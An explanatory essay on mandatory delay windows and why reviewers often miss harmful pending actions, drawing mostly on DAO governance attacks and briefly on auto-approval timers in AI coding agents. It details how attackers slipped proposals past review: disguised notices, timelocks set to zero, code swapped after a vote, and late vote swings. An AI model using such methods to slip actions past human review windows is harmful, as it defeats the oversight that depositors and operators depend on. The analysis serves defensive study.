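# Unwatched delay windows: when a mandatory pause leads to human intervention and when it does not

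## What is a delay window, and what must happen inside it?

A delay window is a mandatory period between when an action is proposed and when it takes effect, during which people can still stop it. Blockchain finance, competition law and AI products all use delay windows, usually because some actions are hard to undo and the delay gives someone a chance to catch a bad one. Making the window longer does not guarantee that anyone will catch it.

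The most literal example is a timelock, software that holds an approved transaction for a set time before anyone can execute it. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock* describes a version in which one party schedules a change, a minimum delay runs, and an executor can then put the change into effect. Someone with the separate "canceller" role can call it off. US law similarly requires companies planning a large merger to notify the FTC and the Justice Department, the two federal antitrust agencies, and then wait, usually 30 days, before closing the deal.

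The third example is an AI system's queued action. Google's coding tool Jules writes a plan before it writes any code, and the user can approve the plan or ask for changes. If the user navigates away, the plan is eventually approved automatically when a timer runs out. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* presents this as a convenience: "there is no need to babysit."

In all three cases the delay only supplies time. Somebody still has to review the item, which means reading it, working out what it would do, and deciding whether to let it through. Term Finance, a blockchain lending service, lost about $8.5 million in August 2026 to a proposal that nobody had reviewed, although it had been publicly readable for six days (Sawinyh, 2026, *Term Finance*). Review can also happen with hardly any delay. In January 2026 Google gave Jules a second AI agent that critiques every plan no human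 has to approve; Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports 9.5% fewer task failures for a small amount of extra planning time. No person takes part in that review, so it does not show when a pause leads to human intervention.

*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) is a taxonomy for software in which people and AI agents share the work. It makes a related distinction between delays of fixed duration and delays that last until another party acknowledges the action. A fixed delay ends whether or not anyone has looked at the action. The second kind ends only after a response, which may be a careless click.

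### DAOs, payloads, vetoers and agents

Much of the evidence on delay windows comes from blockchains, because these shared public ledgers let anyone look up what was pending, for how long, and who acted. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a body whose members vote on proposals that a blockchain program then carries out. Voting power usually comes from tokens that trade publicly, so a stranger can buy influence. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 DAOs with large treasuries and traces how each one moves a proposal from submission to execution.

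A proposal is a formal request for an action, such as making a payment from the treasury or changing a setting. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) divides a proposal into a description in ordinary language and the code that will run if the proposal passes. Only the code, called the payload, has any effect, and the description can misstate what it does, by accident or deliberately.

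A vetoer is a named person or group with the power to cancel a pending action. Ma and colleagues call much the same role a "guardian". Pahari and colleagues found that a multi-signature wallet, an account that several people control jointly, usually holds the veto.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives that report's definition of an AI agent as a system that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. Such systems are now ordinary commercial products, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used ones. AI agents also have a gap between description and payload, and it can be wider than in a DAO. A Jules user approves a plan before the code exists, so there is no payload to read yet.

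### The chain that has to hold

For a person to stop a harmful action inside the window, four things must happen. Someone notices the item, understands what it would do, decides to object, and has both the authority and the time left to stop it. The chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(stopped) = P(notices) × P(understands, given noticing) × P(objects, given understanding) × P(stops it in time, given objecting)

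Each factor after the first covers only the cases that remain after the earlier ones, so the multiplication is valid even though the links surely depend on one another. The formula covers only harmful items and leaves out the downside of blocking good ones.

Each link can fail on its own. Pahari and colleagues mention a DAO, Yuan Finance, that had a vetoer but still lost to an attacker because the vetoer did not cancel the proposal. They conclude that vetoers must know about every pending proposal. Understanding fails when the payload is obscure. Ma and colleagues found that only 34% of the proposals they checked described the code's actions at all, and that fewer than 30% of those explained them completely, or about one proposal in ten overall. Members who rely on the description therefore usually have an incomplete account of what the code does.

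People can fail to object to a proposal even when they know it is hostile. In the 2024 attack on the lending DAO Compound, two hostile proposals had already lost, and Pahari and colleagues think voters expected the third to lose too and so did not bother to vote against it.

A reviewer's authority to intervene depends partly on how the system is built. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) uses "interruptibility" to mean that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. It cites Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar. A reviewer who sees a problem but has no such control can only report it. If someone else has the control, the reviewer must reach them before the window closes.

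Suppose the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, as are the others in the table; nobody measured them.

| Situation | Notices | Understands | Objects | Stops it in time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Attentive reviewers, longer delay | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Queue that people rarely read | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.032 |
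| Queue that people rarely read, longer delay | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.036 |
| Better noticing, original delay | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

Even when all four links are fairly good, about two in five harmful actions still get through. Lengthening the delay so that the last factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the share of harmful actions stopped by six percentage points when people are watching, and by less than half a point when they are not. The proportional gain is 10% in both cases. But a factor of 0.9 has little room to grow, while a factor of 0.05 could in principle grow twentyfold, so nearly all the possible improvement in the neglected queue would come from getting someone to look.

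The delay is still necessary. AMBCrypto reported on an attack on a DAO called Token of Power in June 2026, in which the attacker created a proposal, voted on it and executed it within a single transaction. There was no timelock, so even diligent reviewers would have had no time to intervene.

The table holds the chance of noticing fixed as the delay grows, but a longer window gives more people a chance to notice an item. Suppose someone opens the queue at random moments, on average once every 100 days. The chance of at least one visit during a window of T days is 1 − e^(−T/100), which is about 7% for seven days and 13% for fourteen. Doubling the delay therefore nearly doubles the chance of noticing, a much larger gain than the table suggests, but still leaves 87% of items unseen. A longer window doesn't help if nobody ever opens the queue, and seven days is enough for a person who opens it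 every Monday to see every item.

Nuclear safety analysts have separated time from thinking in much the same way. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022) is a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for estimating how often people fail at a necessary action. It breaks human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. From these it derives one probability of cognitive failure, Pc. A second probability, Pt, covers the case where the action takes more time than is available. The overall chance of failure is:

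1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Assume that authority is certain, so the last factor in the table depends only on time. The first row then gives 1 − Pc = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648 and 1 − Pt = 0.9. Multiplying these gives a 0.58 probability of success and a 0.42 probability of failure. A longer delay mainly lowers Pt. It can also lower Pc, since people in a hurry read badly, and the NRC lists time pressure and stress among the 20 factors that influence performance. The effect on Pc should matter a good deal for a 30-second window and much less for a week-long one.

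### What happens when the time runs out

A lapse occurs when a delay window ends without a decision. The result depends on the approval rule. Under opt-out approval, a pending action takes effect unless someone objects in time, whereas under opt-in approval it takes effect only if someone approves it.

The chain above describes opt-out approval, where a failure at any link lets the action through. Under opt-in approval, a harmful action that nobody notices does not go ahead. Using the table's figures for understanding and objecting, and assuming that everyone who looks at an item and does not object approves it, a harmful item gets through with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.25 when people notice 90% of items, and 0.014 when they notice 5%. The neglected queue is therefore safer, but it is useless because 95% of the harmless items are stuck in it too. This is why designers choose opt-out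 rules despite the evidence on what gets through when nobody responds.

Some DAOs use both rules in sequence. Pahari and colleagues found that 46 of the 48 DAOs, all except Lido and Frax, require a minimum number of votes in favour before a proposal passes, which is opt-in approval. If a timelock follows the vote, the passed proposal then waits under an opt-out rule and can go ahead unless someone with the power to cancel it does so. In the half of the 48 that vote off the blockchain, a passed proposal generally takes effect only when a trusted party executes it, so inaction after the vote still blocks the change.

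AI products vary more. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research system that sorts an agent's actions by reversibility. Scrolling a page goes ahead automatically, uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and a language model determines whether doubtful cases, such as clicking a button, need approval. Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, a manual page for the coding agent Devin, says that Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback by default before proceeding, and that a "Wait for my approval" button switches the session to opt-in. Cognition's earlier announcement, *Devin 2.1* (2025), describes a different rule, under which Devin waits when it is unsure of its plan and otherwise proceeds. That rule gives little protection against a wrong plan that the agent is confident in, because the human gets no window to stop it.

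Counting a lapse as a refusal can misfire, even though it seems cautious. In a forum thread titled *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, users of the coding tool Cursor complained that the agent's requests to switch modes expire after 15 seconds. If the user is in another window during that time, the software reports a rejection that the user never made. When the request was to stop and plan first, the agent then skips the planning. Whether it is cautious to treat silence as a refusal therefore depends on what the system does next.

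### What a delay is good for even if nobody objects

A delay can give people time to stop an action, but the main purpose of many timelocks is to give users time to leave. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* recommends delays so that users who disagree with a decision can leave before it executes. The delay in Espresso Systems' *SafeExitTimelock* is meant to be long enough for users to get out. Pahari and colleagues describe the delay after a vote as protecting users from the DAO itself. Of the DAOs they studied that vote on the blockchain, nine had no such delay, and the rest had delays of one to three days.

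Withdrawing is easier than stopping a change because it doesn't require anyone's permission or a majority, though a depositor still has to notice the change and understand it. But withdrawing protects only the depositors who do it. If only one in twenty reads the queue, the other nineteen remain exposed to the change.

A delay can also discourage an attacker from trying. Let G be what the attacker stands to gain, C what the attempt costs, and p the attacker's estimate of the chance that someone will stop it. The attempt looks worthwhile as long as (1 − p)G is greater than C, so deterrence requires p to exceed 1 − C/G. For an attack that costs $1 million and would bring in $10 million, that threshold is 0.9, well above the 0.58 for attentive reviewers in the table. Cheap attacks on large treasuries are therefore hard to deter by review alone. But because p is the attacker's estimate, a window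 that nobody is currently watching may still deter an attacker who does not know that. Pahari and colleagues argue that a vetoer would have discouraged the Compound attackers from starting.

The wait can also raise C. Many DAOs require a proposer to hold a minimum number of tokens until execution, and let anyone cancel the proposal if the holding falls below that minimum. An attacker must then keep that money in tokens for the whole delay, even though their price may well collapse if the attack succeeds. This cost applies whether or not anyone reads the proposal.

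## What happened when nobody read the pending proposals?

Term Finance is a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain that matches borrowers and lenders at fixed interest rates. The money it lost in August 2026 came from its vaults, which are pools of depositors' money invested by outside managers called curators. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) reports that, according to Term's documentation, a queued change to a vault waits seven days, during which depositors can vote to veto it. If they do nothing, the change takes effect. Requiring depositors to approve every change would probably have prevented curators from updating the vaults' settings, because curators change them fairly often and hardly any depositors vote.

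The notice on each change began, "Vote YES to VETO the curator's proposed vault parameter changes." Sawinyh, who reconstructed the attack from blockchain records a few hours after it happened, found the same wording on all four earlier proposals for the ETH Meta Vault, which held ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. Those proposals were for routine changes, such as switching a health check on or off.

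### Six days in public

On Monday, August 17, an attacker put 0.5 ETH, worth about $1,000, into that vault. Minutes later the attacker created a fifth proposal under the usual notice. It came from a six-minute-old contract, whereas the curator's address had created the first four. Anyone could read the proposal while voting was open, which was six days and one hour.

The address of the contract that would pay the attacker appeared six times in the payload's 17 instructions. Nobody vetoed the proposal. Voting closed at 06:25:35 UTC on Sunday, August 23, and the attacker executed the proposal 12 seconds later.

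A second safeguard should still have delayed the attacker. The account controlling the vault had a timelock of 608,400 seconds, just over seven days. But the proposal's first instruction set that delay to zero, which let the rest run immediately. In the same transaction, they recalled the vault's invested money and sent 2,841.74 ETH to the attacker. A second transaction 22 minutes later took about 1.68 million USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, from five other vaults. The total was about $8.46 million at that morning's prices.

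The five USDC proposals had been public for about two days. Their titles were three dots and their descriptions were blank, which should have looked odd even to a depositor who couldn't read code. But the genuine notices were sometimes poor too. When the curator tried to shut down the ETH vault after the theft, the description read "The curator has proposed changing shutdown vault to ." with the last word missing. A regular reader of the queue might have mistaken a blank description for carelessness.

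Published accounts disagree about why the seven-day delay failed. *Governance as an Attack Surface*, by the crypto investment manager Sentora, notes that some describe an attack that bypassed the delay, while others describe a delay that ran out in public without a veto. Both are partly right, because there were two waits. The six-day vote ran its full length without anyone stopping the proposal, and the attacker removed the seven-day timelock before it could delay the theft.

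Anmol (2026), in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)*, wrote on September 2 that nobody had publicly explained why a proposal could alter the timelock. One plausible reason is that depositors needed some control over the timelock to cancel pending proposals, and that control also covered its length. Anyone who read them during those six days could have seen both the theft and the instruction that would remove the next chance to stop it.

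Checking the queue once a week would probably have been enough to find the proposal. The window lasted 145 of the week's 168 hours, so a person who checked at any fixed hour each week had about an 86% chance of checking while it was open. Rekt's *Term Labs*, written by an anonymous author, reports that the first public alert came from a monitoring bot on August 23 and listed transactions that had already gone through. Sentora runs a different kind of alert, which is triggered when someone submits a risky proposal.

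### Who could have voted against it?

Sawinyh calculated that the attacker owned 0.017% of the ETH vault's shares, and concluded that the attack had never required a majority. Two later analyses, Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover* and BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026), put the attacker's share of the votes at about 90.66%. Both figures are correct, but they have different denominators. A deposit did not come with a vote. Depositors first had to "wrap" their shares, which means exchanging them one for one for a separate voting token, and almost nobody had. Before the attack, a single account with 0.05 wrapped shares made up the vault's entire electorate. The attacker wrapped 0.4852 shares, which gives:

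0.4852 ÷ 2,838.48 = 0.017% of all the vault's shares

0.4852 ÷ 0.5352 = 90.66% of the wrapped shares

So the attack needed a majority, but only of the wrapped shares. Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against such losses, puts the cost of control at less than $30. That figure fits the $5 it found the attacker deposited in each of the five USDC vaults, but it leaves out the half an ether spent on the larger vault.

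Rekt lists a 50% support threshold and a 5% minimum for participation in votes. Both were percentages of wrapped shares, so one person with half a share could meet them alone. Proposing a change required no voting power.

The curators' changes passed because nobody objected, but the attacker's proposal needed yes votes. This complicates the idea, in the title of Sawinyh's article, that silence approved the theft. BlockSec found that the voting contract would execute a proposal only if yes votes sufficiently outweighed no votes and enough of the voting tokens were cast. The attacker's own yes vote met both conditions. Approval was formally opt-in, but the electorate was so small that it worked like opt-out approval.

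The copied notice made the proposal look routine and also misstated what a YES vote would do. On a genuine proposal, a successful YES vote cancelled the curator's change. The attacker kept that wording but supplied different instructions, so that a successful YES vote carried out the theft. A depositor who trusted the notice and voted YES to block the change would have added to the attacker's majority.

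By BlockSec's account, the contract counted voting power as it stood when the proposal was created. A depositor who found the proposal an hour later, saw through the notice and wrapped some shares to vote against it would have been too late. The only other eligible voter held 0.05 shares against the attacker's 0.4852. BlockSec also found no guardian who could cancel the proposal. In terms of the chain of four links, nobody appears to have noticed the proposal, but depositors could not have voted it down even if they had.

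Depositors could still have withdrawn their money or warned Term Labs, the company behind the service. After the theft, Term Labs revoked the DAOs' powers over all six vaults. If it could have done the same during the six days, one warning might have been enough. Nexus Mutual says some depositors did wrap shares to fight back, which pushed the attacker below half of the votes in two USDC vaults and saved two ETH strategy vaults. That is hard to reconcile with a vote count fixed in advance, unless the attacker still needed new proposals in those vaults.

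The largest depositor in the ETH Meta Vault wrapped 2,837 shares at 07:59 UTC, about an hour and a half after the money had gone. Sawinyh puts the vault's total at 2,838.48 shares, so that one account held more than 99.9% of them, possibly on behalf of many people. Even so, the usual explanation for unread proposals, that each small holder leaves the reading to the others, does not fit a vault where one account held nearly all the shares.

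Wrapping those shares before August 17 would have helped even if their owner had never read a proposal, because the 5% minimum would have applied to a much larger number of shares. The attacker would have needed about 149 shares to reach it (x = 0.05 × (2,837 + x)), which would have cost around $370,000 at August 23 prices. That is several hundred times what the attacker actually spent, though still far less than the $6.8 million in the vault. The attack would also have failed if the big holder had voted no.

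The prospect of review could hardly have deterred anyone with $1,000 at stake and $8.5 million to gain. Under the rule in the previous section, such an attacker should go ahead unless the chance of being stopped exceeds about 99.99%.

### Five earlier votes with no votes

Nexus Mutual counted five veto votes at Term between August 2025 and June 2026, and nobody voted in any of them. This information was public, so the attacker could look it up too.

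The lack of votes on five proposals is weak evidence that depositors neglected them. The earlier proposals were apparently harmless, and under a veto rule a depositor who reads a harmless proposal has no reason to vote, so the record would look the same whether or not anyone had read them. The number of wrapped shares is better evidence, because depositors had to wrap shares before they could use the veto. Only 0.05 shares in the ETH vault were wrapped, so practically none of the money in it carried a usable veto.

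Term Labs does not appear to have published a full post-mortem. Rekt found neither a completed technical account nor a plan to reimburse depositors. The Block's article, last updated on October 19, still lists the failure of the timelock and the veto as unexplained. The closest substitute is a Term Labs statement, which the hardware wallet maker OneKey summarized in *Term Labs Says Affected Vault Fixed-Rate Lending Positions Have Been Restored* (2026). In the statement, Term Labs confirmed that the attacker's proposals cut the delays to zero, which bypassed the period meant for depositors to object.

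None of these accounts identifies anyone whose job was to read the queue. Sawinyh lists people who could have read it, including depositors and the six curators named when the vaults launched, but having access didn't make them responsible for checking it. Without an answer from Term Labs, it is unclear whether an assigned reader missed the proposal or nobody was assigned.

### Synthetify and Yuan Finance

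An earlier, smaller case was similar. In October 2023 an attacker used a proposal to take $230,000 from Synthetify, a service on the Solana blockchain. The proposal was open for seven days and no other member voted, so the attacker must have supplied the yes votes needed to pass it.

Silence is much more informative here than in Term's earlier votes, where it was ambiguous. Members who understood a proposal to empty their treasury would have had an obvious reason to vote no. Some may have seen it and no longer cared, or assumed that others would deal with it, but the simplest explanation is that nobody looked. Synthetify's members had seven days, about a day longer than Term's depositors, but the extra time made no difference.

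A vetoer can cancel a hostile proposal that inattentive members miss, but having one does not guarantee that this will happen. BlockSec recommends a vetoer for systems like Term's. Yuan Finance already had one, and it failed to cancel the hostile proposal.

Unlike Term's depositors, the vetoer could stop the proposal without gathering votes, but having that power did not ensure that the vetoer would check for proposals. The lesson Pahari and colleagues drew from the case suggests that the vetoer failed to notice this one. If the vetoer did see it and left it alone, the failure was in understanding the proposal or objecting to it, and an alert would have achieved little. BlockSec's recommendation to pair the guardian with a monitored feed of proposals addresses the failure to notice.

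### Tornado Cash: members looked and approved

A DAO manages Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. In May 2023 the DAO's members approved a proposal that an attacker had described as using the same logic as one they had already passed. The new proposal's code contained an additional function, which let the attacker delete the code after the vote and put different code at the same address.

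The replacement code gave the attacker more than a million fake votes, enough to control the DAO. Over the following week the attacker took more than $1 million from the governance system, according to Fortune (2023). About 470,000 of the DAO's own tokens had been sold by that Friday. But control of the DAO did not extend to most of the pools holding users' money. BeInCrypto identified one exception, a pool on another blockchain that held about $928,000 and whose code the attacker could have changed.

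The members regained control only because the attacker offered it. The attacker submitted a second proposal to undo most of the changes, and it passed by an overwhelming majority. The members could not have forced the reversal themselves, because by then the attacker had more votes than they did.

This attack got past people who were paying attention. Ma and colleagues' comparison of descriptions with code suggests that members often have only a partial account of what a proposal does, and here the description was misleading. It was also familiar, which probably made members less careful. Rereading a proposal they had already examined would seem like wasted effort, and the attacker was relying on that.

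The swap after the vote is a separate problem, because even a member who had understood every line of the original code would not have read the code that eventually ran. To guard against this, that member would have had to ask whether the code could change after approval, and vote no because it could.

### BonkDAO: six days of voting and no delay afterwards

The largest loss among these cases happened at BonkDAO, which controls a treasury connected with the cryptocurrency BONK. Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* reports that an attacker submitted a proposal around June 30, 2026. Its description promised a reward for voting yes, while a hidden instruction moved money out of the treasury. The proposal needed votes equal to 1% of all BONK tokens to pass, and the attacker spent about $4.4 million on enough tokens to reach that threshold. It passed on July 6 and executed at once, taking about $20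 million.

The proposal had been public for about six days by the end of the vote, nearly as long as Term's, so members had time to read the payload and vote no. Blockaid, which sells a tool for blocking such transactions, attributes the loss partly to the missing timelock. It argues that instant execution gave nobody a chance to react, which is true only of the period after the vote.

BonkDAO's low voting threshold made the attack cheap, but it also meant that a small opposition might have been enough to defeat the proposal. The security firm Neodyme describes a common rule that a proposal fails if it gets more no votes than yes votes, even if it has reached its threshold. If BonkDAO followed that rule, holders of slightly more than 1% of the tokens could have defeated an attacker who held 1%. Term's depositors had no comparable option once the attacker's proposal existed.

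Almost every vote cast at BonkDAO belonged to the attacker. The proposal's description promised a reward, which gave members who saw and believed it a reason to vote yes. Very few did, so most probably never saw the proposal. Some may have recognized a scam and ignored it, without realizing that doing so could cost the treasury $20 million.

A timelock after the vote would still have been useful. During voting, members may assume that a bad proposal will fail, as voters apparently did with the third hostile proposal at Compound in 2024. They can no longer assume this once it has passed, and an alert about a passed proposal that moves $20 million is much harder to dismiss than an alert about another submission. But members had just ignored the proposal for six days, so the benefit of a few more days would have depended almost entirely on whether the result reached someone with the power to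 cancel it.

BonkDAO's attacker also took a much larger financial risk than Term's. If the whole $4.4 million had been at stake, a 78% chance of being stopped would have made the attack unprofitable on average. The actual threshold is higher because the attacker could have resold the tokens after a failed attempt. Visible, regular review might still have deterred this attacker, whereas the attempt at Term cost so little that it was worth making at almost any odds.

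### Which link broke in each case

Placing each case on the chain takes some guesswork, because people can read a proposal without leaving a record. The table lists the earliest link that probably failed and any later link that was also weak. These cases all ended in losses, so they cannot show how often an unread queue leads to a loss.

| Case | Time open to members | Earliest link that broke | Other weak links |
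|---|---|---|---|
| Term Finance, 2026 | 6 days for the ETH vault, 2 for the USDC vaults | Noticing | Understanding, because the notice misstated what a YES vote did; stopping, because almost nobody had a vote and no one could cancel |
| Synthetify, 2023 | 7 days | Noticing | None established |
| Yuan Finance | A vetoer could cancel | Noticing, most likely | Possibly understanding or objecting |
| Tornado Cash, 2023 | A vote in which members took part | Understanding | Stopping, once the attacker held most of the votes |
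| BonkDAO, 2026 | About 6 days | Noticing, most likely | Understanding, because the transfer was hidden; stopping, because nothing delayed execution after the vote |

A reliable alert could have fixed the first failure in four of the five cases, although Term's depositors would still have had to withdraw or rely on Term Labs to act. An alert would not have helped at Tornado Cash, because members were already voting on the proposal. Another week of voting probably would not have helped by itself either, because finding the additional function required someone suspicious enough to compare the new code with the proposal it was supposed to repeat.

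## Which DAO attacks were stopped during the delay, and by whom?

DAOs sometimes stop hostile proposals in time, and the broadest evidence on how they do it comes from a study of 48 DAOs by Pahari and colleagues. The study covers the Ethereum DAOs with the largest treasuries in May 2024, excluding any that restricted decisions to a small group or had held no vote in the previous six months. Because the sample favors large, active organizations, it probably makes DAOs look better supervised than they usually are.

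The 24 DAOs that vote on the blockchain wait at most three days after a vote before carrying out the result, and nine of them don't wait. A person who checks the queue at a fixed hour each week has a 14% to 43% chance of checking during a delay of one to three days. Members can also act before and during the vote. Eleven DAOs leave one to seven days between a proposal and the start of voting, and eight leave no time.

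Fifteen of the 48 have no overseer, so nobody can veto a hostile proposal or refuse to certify it. Certifying means confirming that a vote met the rules, so that the result can take effect. Where an overseer or proposer can cancel a proposal, people do use that power late in the process. Aave, a lending DAO, has cancelled nine proposals after certification. These were not necessarily attacks, since a proposal can also become unwise when market conditions change.

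### Five failures in ten attacks

Pahari and colleagues counted 28 past incidents in *SoK*, a survey by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024). They classed 16 as governance attacks, which a different governance design would have prevented. Six of these exploited bugs in the governance code. In the other ten, the attacker acquired enough tokens to sway the vote, and five of those ten attacks failed.

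In each of the five failed attacks, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it, though the study does not establish that the party did so every time. The study mentions only one successful attack on a DAO with a vetoer, Yuan Finance, where the vetoer was inactive. If the other four successful attacks were on DAOs without a trusted party, then five of the six attacks on DAOs with one failed, and all four attacks on DAOs without one succeeded.

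That is a lopsided split for such a small sample. If overseers made no difference and the five failures fell at random among the ten attacks, the chance of all five landing in the overseen group would be:

C(6,5) ÷ C(10,5) = 6 ÷ 252 = 2.4%

But the sample favors this result, because Pahari and colleagues kept only attacks that a better governance design would have prevented and excluded bribery and disguised proposals. A vetoer might well miss a disguised proposal, as the members of Tornado Cash did. DAOs that appoint an overseer may also have more attentive teams in general.

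Stopped attacks probably also get less publicity, because no money goes missing. Suppose every successful attack becomes public but only a fraction r of stopped attacks do. If the public record shows equal numbers of each, the true share stopped is 1 ÷ (1 + r). That is two-thirds if half of the stopped attacks become public, and 80% if a quarter do. Even without this problem, ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, because the 95% confidence interval around five in ten runs from 19% to 81%.

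Missing cases could also weaken the argument for overseers. In 2024, Compound's voters defeated two hostile proposals without a vetoer before a third passed. If three similar defeats at DAOs without an overseer were missing from the ten, the 2.4% would rise to 18%. The study reasonably supports the idea that overseers help, but it can't show how often a delay leads someone to intervene.

### Moonwell: a warning the next day

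The attack on Moonwell, a lending service, is documented in more detail. On Tuesday, March 24, 2026, an attacker bought about 40 million MFAM, the voting token for Moonwell's Moonriver version. DL News' *How an attacker spent just $1,808 to hold an entire crypto project* reports that buying the tokens, making the proposal and casting enough votes to pass the minimum turnout took 11 minutes. The proposal, titled "Protocol Recovery - Admin Migration," would have given the attacker control of seven lending markets and about $1.08 million of users' money, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026).

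On Wednesday, the security firm Blockful called the proposal an attack. It had found that the contract that would receive control of the markets already held the transactions needed to drain them. By Thursday, 68% of the votes cast were against the proposal. Voting closed on Friday, and a 24-hour timelock would follow if the proposal passed.

Blockful was an outsider, and none of the coverage mentions Moonwell hiring it. It gave the earliest warning on record, with about two days of voting left, though someone else may have noticed first. Members evidently responded to the warning.

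Only existing holders could vote the proposal down because, as at Term Finance, tokens bought after it opened didn't count. But Moonwell had existing holders with substantial voting power. The exchange MEXC cites Blockful's finding that one earlier proposer had at least 48.8 million votes, enough on their own to outvote the attacker's known holding.

Blockful still didn't trust the 68% lead, because the attacker might have had more tokens in other wallets and could vote with them at the last moment. A rough calculation supports its caution. If the attacker's 40 million votes made up the other 32%, about 85 million votes opposed the proposal, and the attacker would have needed about 45 million more to tie. At the average price the attacker had already paid, those would have cost about $2,000, though buying so many would have pushed the price up.

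Attackers have used this tactic elsewhere. At Compound, 82% of the votes for the third proposal arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the attackers had about twice as many tokens as forum members had suspected. In October 2026, a last-minute vote gave an attacker control of the DAO behind Hifi Finance, and about $1 million of collateral then moved, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*. Members who check the tally a day before voting ends can therefore get a false sense of safety. Pahari and colleagues found only four DAOs with rules to prevent late swings, for example by extending the vote or accepting only "no" votes on the last day.

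Blockful instead recommended using Moonwell's "Break Glass Guardian," an account held by three community volunteers. Any two of them could bypass the timelock and move control to a safe address, so the attacker's proposal would have no effect even if it passed.

The final result is unclear because DL News and The Block both published before voting closed. In August, Web3 is Going Just Great's *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year* (2026) listed "a $1 million governance attack in March" among Moonwell's exploits, but didn't say whether the attacker got the money. That figure is close to the amount at risk, so it may not describe a loss. The Moonwell case is good evidence that an outside warning can bring out voters within two days, but these sources don't confirm that the attack was stopped.

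### Binance and Reserve: monitoring systems

In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance said its monitoring system had found a proposal that threatened a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*. Fewer than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect. Binance urged the project's team to gather votes, and the members rejected the proposal.

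Binance also contacted other exchanges that listed the token, and they suspended deposits. An attacker usually needs somewhere to sell stolen tokens, so the suspensions would make the attack less profitable even if the vote failed. The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026) reports that the Korean exchange Upbit also suspended deposits in that case, but only after the treasury had lost the money.

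The account comes from Binance, which has not named the project, so outsiders cannot check it against the blockchain. Binance emphasizes that neither the project nor any outside security firm had alerted the company. The project's members may have already known about the proposal, but the call to mobilize votes suggests they weren't doing enough about it.

A project can also pay for monitoring. *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026), published by the monitoring company Hypernative, describes an attempt on its customer Reserve some months before the BonkDAO attack. Hypernative says the two proposals were nearly identical, but Reserve noticed the one it faced and voted it down within 24 hours, while BonkDAO's members had about six days. Hypernative has a product to sell, though, and Reserve may have differed from BonkDAO in other ways, such as how many of its members vote.

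### Yam Finance: two attacks four years apart

In July 2022 an attacker used a governance proposal to try to take the treasury of Yam Finance, an investment project run by a DAO. The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022) reports that the attacker launched the proposal on July 7 and concealed it using internal transactions, which are calls from one blockchain program to another and are easier to overlook than ordinary transactions. The project's team found the proposal two days later and stopped it.

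Someone tried again in September 2026. Whale Alert's *YAM Finance faces governance takeover attempt* (2026) reports that the attacker gathered about 504,000 YAM tokens, enough to reach the minimum turnout alone, and submitted a proposal that put about $337,000 at risk. The proposal could have put the attacker in line to become administrator of Yam's timelock, so the attacker was targeting the delay itself, as at Term.

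Whale Alert published on September 2, while the vote was open, and no one appears to have reported the result since. The 2022 success is weak evidence about 2026 because the people who found the first proposal may have left.

| Case | Who noticed | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yam, July 2022 | The project's team | Two days after the proposal | Stopped |
| Reserve, before July 2026 | The project, using a paid monitor | Within 24 hours | Voted down |
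| Moonwell, March 2026 | Blockful, an outside firm | The next day | Not reported |
| Unnamed DAO, August 2026 | Binance, an exchange | Under 48 hours before it could take effect | Voted down |
| Yam, September 2026 | Not reported | While voting was open | Not reported |

No ordinary member appears in the second column. This may be partly because security firms have good reason to announce the attacks they spot, while a member's forum warning may never reach the press. But members cast the deciding votes at Reserve and at the DAO Binance warned. Many people who never read the queue will apparently vote once someone credible tells them that a particular proposal is a theft.

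All the dated warnings came while voting was still open, so in these cases people used the voting period more than the timelock after it. Stopping an attack during the timelock requires someone who can cancel a proposal that has already passed, and DAOs disagree about whether anyone should have that power.

### Does a vetoer have too much power?

A vetoer can cancel good proposals as well as bad ones. Pahari and colleagues, who argue strongly for oversight, also write that vetoers "cripple the promise of decentralized governance." Their example is Venus, a lending DAO where a proposal to take control of the treasury had a majority of the votes. The vetoer cancelled it, which protected the treasury but meant that one party had overruled the majority.

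Defenders of vetoers can reply that the majority at Venus was a majority of tokens, which anyone can buy. A buyer can vote to empty the treasury and then sell the tokens, so the result may not reflect what long-term members want. Without a veto, members also have to defeat every attempt, because an attacker needs to win only once. Compound's members accepted this argument after the 2024 attack and voted to appoint a vetoer.

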